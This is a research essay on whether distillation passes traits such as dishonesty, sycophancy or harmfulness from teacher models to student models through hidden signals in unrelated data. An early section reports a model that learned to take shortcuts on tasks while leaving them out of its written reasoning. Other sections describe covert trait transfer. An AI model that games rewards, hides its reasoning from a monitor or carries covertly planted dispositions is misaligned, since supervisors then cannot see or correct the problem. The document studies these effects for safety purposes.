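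A confidently wrong student is unreliable, and a supervisor who trusts its confidence will be misled. But the student may believe what its scores imply, in which case it is honest but mistaken. To show deception, researchers would need evidence that the student had the right answer and favoured the wrong one anyway.

### When training penalises admissions

A model's written reasoning can sometimes provide evidence of a shortcut, because models often mention a shortcut before taking it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how training can remove these admissions without removing the shortcuts. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

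The model was trained with reinforcement learning, which made higher-scoring attempts at tasks more likely. In distillation, it would have learned to match a teacher's outputs. The result therefore can't show whether a distilled student inherits dishonesty, but it does show what can happen when a supervisor penalises a model for what it admits.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

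The 61% refers to words, so it doesn't mean the model took 61% fewer shortcuts openly. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number rose by 26%, in line with the features of its solutions. It would have taken about 11 silently and 89 openly at first, and 46 silently and 80 openly at the end. Openly discussed shortcuts would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones quadrupled.

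Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the decline in the first run.

Of these experiments, this one bears most directly on whether a model misleads a supervisor who can't check it, since anyone relying on the model's reasoning would have seen fewer signs of a growing problem. But it measures how open the model is more than what the model believes. Leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning isn't the same as denying it, and the model may have learned to avoid certain words without aiming to hide what it did. The omission still affects a supervisor much as the human simulator does, which says what a person would approve of.

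How much a model can leave out of its reasoning also depends on how well it controls what it writes there. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet.

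## Traits passed from teacher to student

Cloud, Le and colleagues found that students acquired a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they call subliminal learning. They describe this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in April 2026. If a developer distills a dishonest teacher, deleting every dishonest answer from the training data may therefore not be enough to protect the student.

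In the main experiment, the teacher was a language model with an added preference, such as a love of owls. The preference came from fine-tuning or from an instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. The teacher continued lists of random numbers, and a filter discarded answers in the wrong format, which made up 23% to 38% of the total, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The student, a fresh copy of the original model, trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers and came to share the preference without ever seeing the instruction.

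Harmful dispositions can pass in the same way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) notes that students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned after training on its numbers, code or written reasoning. Nature Asia, the publisher's news service, reports that the effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as GPT-4.1. It also reports that students gave harmful answers even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

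Other checks suggest that the numbers carry no readable message. Language models that inspected the data couldn't identify the animal, and shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026).

Vo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model. When asked to choose an animal, their teachers always named owls. Students trained only on numbers the teachers generated named owls in 55.6% of answers, while the original model named them in none of 300. The researchers picked two of the three teachers because most of those teachers' answers passed the filter, so a typical teacher might transmit less.

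### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start with the same weights (parameters) as their teacher. Suppose training has changed the teacher's weights by a small step Δ. For some input, let J be the table of derivatives showing how each weight affects each output. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ.

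The student takes one small step of gradient descent on the squared difference between the outputs. With a learning rate of η, its step is

s = η × JᵀJΔ

The component of this step along the teacher's step has the same sign as

Δ · s = η × ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher along Δ. This holds for any input, including random noise. If the teacher took a gradient descent step that lowered some loss, such as a loss for failing to name owls, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

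For example, suppose a network has two weights and the teacher's step is (0.2, 0.1). On an unrelated input, the output rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output rises by 3 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's step is 0.1 × 0.5 × (3, −1) = (0.15, −0.05). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of the two steps, Δ · s, is still positive, at 0.025.

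This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights. Its output might also be 0.5 too low, but its derivatives might be −2 and 1. Its step would then be (−0.1, 0.05), and Δ · s would be −0.015. The step would bring the student's output closer to the teacher's while moving its weights against the change that produced the trait.

The theorem covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts over many steps. They gave a digit classifier three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits through its ten ordinary outputs, and a student with the same starting weights learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

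Over 100 runs, the students recognised 55.3% of real digits on average, although they had never trained on a digit or a label. Their training steps were almost unrelated to the direction that would have improved digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive at 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the overlap from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about the same as guessing, while the students still matched the extra outputs just as well. This fix needs correct labels for the hidden task, so a developer could use it only against a trait they already knew about.

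*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the mathematics to this kind of network. In its account, the number of extra outputs limits how much can pass to the student, and noise works better than real images because it activates more of the network. The paper's experiments confirm that the student needs the teacher's starting weights.

The theorem allows zero transfer even when teacher and student start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, tested this with ordinary networks as well as quantum ones. They trained a network to classify both digits and clothing, then trained a copy, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. Students started from the original network and learned only to match the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. A small, simple student network acquired about 41% of the teacher's confusion, but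 convolutional networks, a standard type for images, acquired almost none. In those networks, retraining the teacher on clothing hardly changed its digit outputs. In the experiment with extra outputs, transfer also weakened when the teacher had moved far from the shared starting point, where the approximation behind the theorem becomes inaccurate.

### What the student learns from the numbers

The theorem doesn't show what changes inside a language model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) argues that the student mostly learns a steering vector, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the model's internal activity. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activity in roughly one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. The student can best reproduce those changes by shifting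 its own activity in the same direction. Since that direction also affects answers about animals, the student's favourite animal changes too.

They tested this by intervening on both models. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared.

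The account also helps explain why some traits do not pass from teacher to student. Among 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer the ones whose direction could change the original model's preference. Different models represent the same animal with different directions, which would explain why transfer between models is rare.

Hadley and Gultepe got a different result in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their students learned to imitate the steering vector when it had produced the teacher's preference, but not when an instruction had, although the instructed teachers' students changed their preferences as much or more. The results may differ partly because Blank and colleagues measured the shift caused by the teacher's actual instruction, while Hadley and Gultepe used a vector derived from questions about each animal. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to learn a new steering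 vector from the instructed teachers' data.

They suggest that the link between a trait and particular numbers is an accident of random structure in the weights. To test this, they added noise to the original model's weights before making the teacher and student from it. Noise should have weakened the transfer if meaningful associations carried the trait, but the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

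Each training example carries very little of the signal, but small effects in the same direction add up, much as in the digit experiment. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each answer by how much more likely the teacher's instruction made it. These scores correlated only weakly with the effect of a single training step (0.05 to 0.27). When the researchers grouped answers by score and trained on each group for 200 steps, the correlations rose to between 0.77 and 0.85.

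A student may also acquire a trait related to the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's data changed a student's preference for each of 30 similar options, such as colours. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, at least one other option gained more than the teacher's preferred option. The teacher's preferred option still gained the most about 25% of the time, compared with 3% if the gains across the 30 options had been random.

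A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known trait could miss a related one. For example, a teacher that writes reassuring software reports might produce a student that flatters its users.

### When the trait fails to appear

Most of the experiments on language models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how complex it can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the transfer of traits was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. When the trait was a preference for wolves, the original Qwen2.5-7B model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers, while students did so in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512.

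The rank-32 students had trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, and when the researchers tested them without it, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, and only with optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight separately. The digit classifiers trained all their weights and still acquired the hidden ability, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation, but it seems to matter in language models.

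Results for the same model can also conflict. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, students of instructed Llama teachers named the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used more training data and tuned the training settings for each model.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) provides evidence that when a student fails to acquire its teacher's trait, the cause is the student's training. The researchers searched for a system prompt that made a teacher's numbers as predictable as possible. In 18 of 20 runs with Qwen, the prompt they found named the teacher's preferred animal. The search also recovered the animal from the numbers of Llama teachers whose students had barely changed, so the information was in the data. When the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens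 to the students' prompts, or trained only the layer that converts tokens into vectors, the Llama students acquired the preference too.

Using a different student model is a partial safeguard. Hu and colleagues used a method that scores existing preference data by how well each comparison fits an instruction such as "You are extremely sycophantic." A model with 1 billion parameters used these scores to select 25,000 comparisons from 740,000. The selected comparisons appear to have nothing to do with sycophancy, but training on them made five student models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the model that selected them. Evidently, the choice of data can transmit a trait even between models that don't share weights.

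### Whether the student's trait is weaker or stronger

Students that learn by imitation usually show the trait less than their teachers do. Askin and colleagues used teachers that had learned to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The students, all Llama 3.1 8B models, trained on the teachers' filtered answers to general questions, or on mathematics. Some learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only imitating its text.

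The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the trait. The last column is the student's increase divided by the gap between the teacher and the untrained student.

| Trait and training | Untrained student | Teacher | Trained student | Share inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls: numbers, first student (Vo and colleagues) | 0 | 100 | 55.6 | 56% |
| Owls: numbers, tenth student in a chain (Vo and colleagues) | 0 | 100 | 21.1 | 21% |
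| Harm: teacher's general answers (Askin and colleagues) | 6.7 | 83.3 | 57.6 | 66% |
| Harm: teacher's probabilities on general answers (Askin and colleagues) | 6.7 | 83.3 | 71.5 | 85% |
| Harm: teacher's mathematics answers (Askin and colleagues) | 6.7 | 83.3 | 25.6 | 25% |
| Harm: teacher's probabilities on correct mathematics solutions (Askin and colleagues) | 6.7 | 83.3 | 21.8 | 20% |

The last row is the most troubling. The students trained on reference solutions that the teacher hadn't written, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token, yet the students' rate of harmful answers tripled. Filtering the text can't remove a trait that passes through the probabilities. Richer soft labels improve a student's skill, but they can also make it inherit more of a bad disposition.

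*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar range for teachers steered towards undesirable behaviour. On 100 harmful requests, the students' transfer ratios were 0.25 and 0.32 for Llama-2 at the stronger steering levels and up to 0.61 for Qwen2.5.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that when one model trains the next over repeated rounds of fine-tuning, traits mostly persist or fade. The main exception was continual preference training, in which each round trained the previous round's model to prefer some responses over others. This could strengthen a trait while the model's writing stayed coherent. Restarting from the original model each round prevented the growth.

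A student can also retain more of a trait than its answers show. By the tenth generation, the students in Vo and colleagues' experiment named owls in 21.1% of answers, but their internal activity had shifted about 57% as far as the teachers' had. Without the usual system prompt, they never named owls, so a test without it would have suggested that they had lost the trait, but the shift was still there. When the researchers added the tenth-generation students' shift to the original model, that model named owls in 19% of answers, even without the prompt. What the students learned depends on the prompt they trained with, so they need not be hiding anything from a supervisor.

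### Correcting a teacher's bad disposition

Distillation made the student worse, raising its rate of harmful answers from 6.7% to 57.6%. The teacher's rate was 83.3%, so the student still outperformed its teacher by the standard used for capabilities. It did so because it had copied the teacher incompletely, and further training might have narrowed the gap.

None of these studies found a student that learned from a teacher with a bad disposition and ended up better than both the teacher and its own untrained self. Askin and colleagues did find that a good teacher could correct a bad student. When they used an aligned teacher to train students that had learned to give harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers fell to near the original model's. This worked even with the same harmful text that had misaligned the students, because the teacher's probabilities trained the students away from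 it.

In these experiments, good dispositions passed more completely than bad ones. Askin and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models had already been through extensive safety training. If so, the students were partly returning to what they had already learned, which resembles elicitation. A student whose earlier training had given it bad values might acquire harmful dispositions more easily.

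Later training doesn't necessarily remove a disposition that a student inherited from its teacher. *Imprinting* (2026) compared students of an ordinary teacher with students of a teacher trained to accept harm. After both groups received the same alignment training, the students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less. Common safety tests might not have flagged that teacher. For one model, Qwen3-32B, training the teacher to accept harm halved its harm-avoidance score, from 0.51 to 0.25, but raised its rate of harmful responses on a standard benchmark only from 4.5% to 5.5%.

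Developers can limit a trait they know about. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that kept the student from moving far in the trait's direction, which cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of performance on the main task. A supervisor that doesn't know its judgement is biased couldn't construct this penalty.

### New weights and inherited weights

Born-again networks start from new random weights, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to acquire traits that don't show up in their training data. But students of language models often start as copies of the model their teacher came from. Training them to match the teacher on almost any text can then pull them towards every ability or disposition that the teacher's own training changed. In the digit experiment, the student acquired a useful skill from the teacher's meaningless outputs.

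Combining teachers that started from different weights can weaken this hidden channel. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), a student that matched one teacher's auxiliary outputs reached 64.3% accuracy on a task it had never trained on. Averaging those outputs with those of a second, independently initialised teacher reduced the student's accuracy to 34.8%, and averaging across five teachers reduced it to 19.8%. Averaging cancelled out the teachers' accidental patterns, but it would not cancel out a disposition they all shared.

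Weak-to-strong students usually differ from their supervisors in size, so they can't share all their weights, and a human supervisor has no weights to share. This should protect them from most subliminal learning of the original kind, but not from a bias in the labels themselves, which a student can learn whatever its initial weights.
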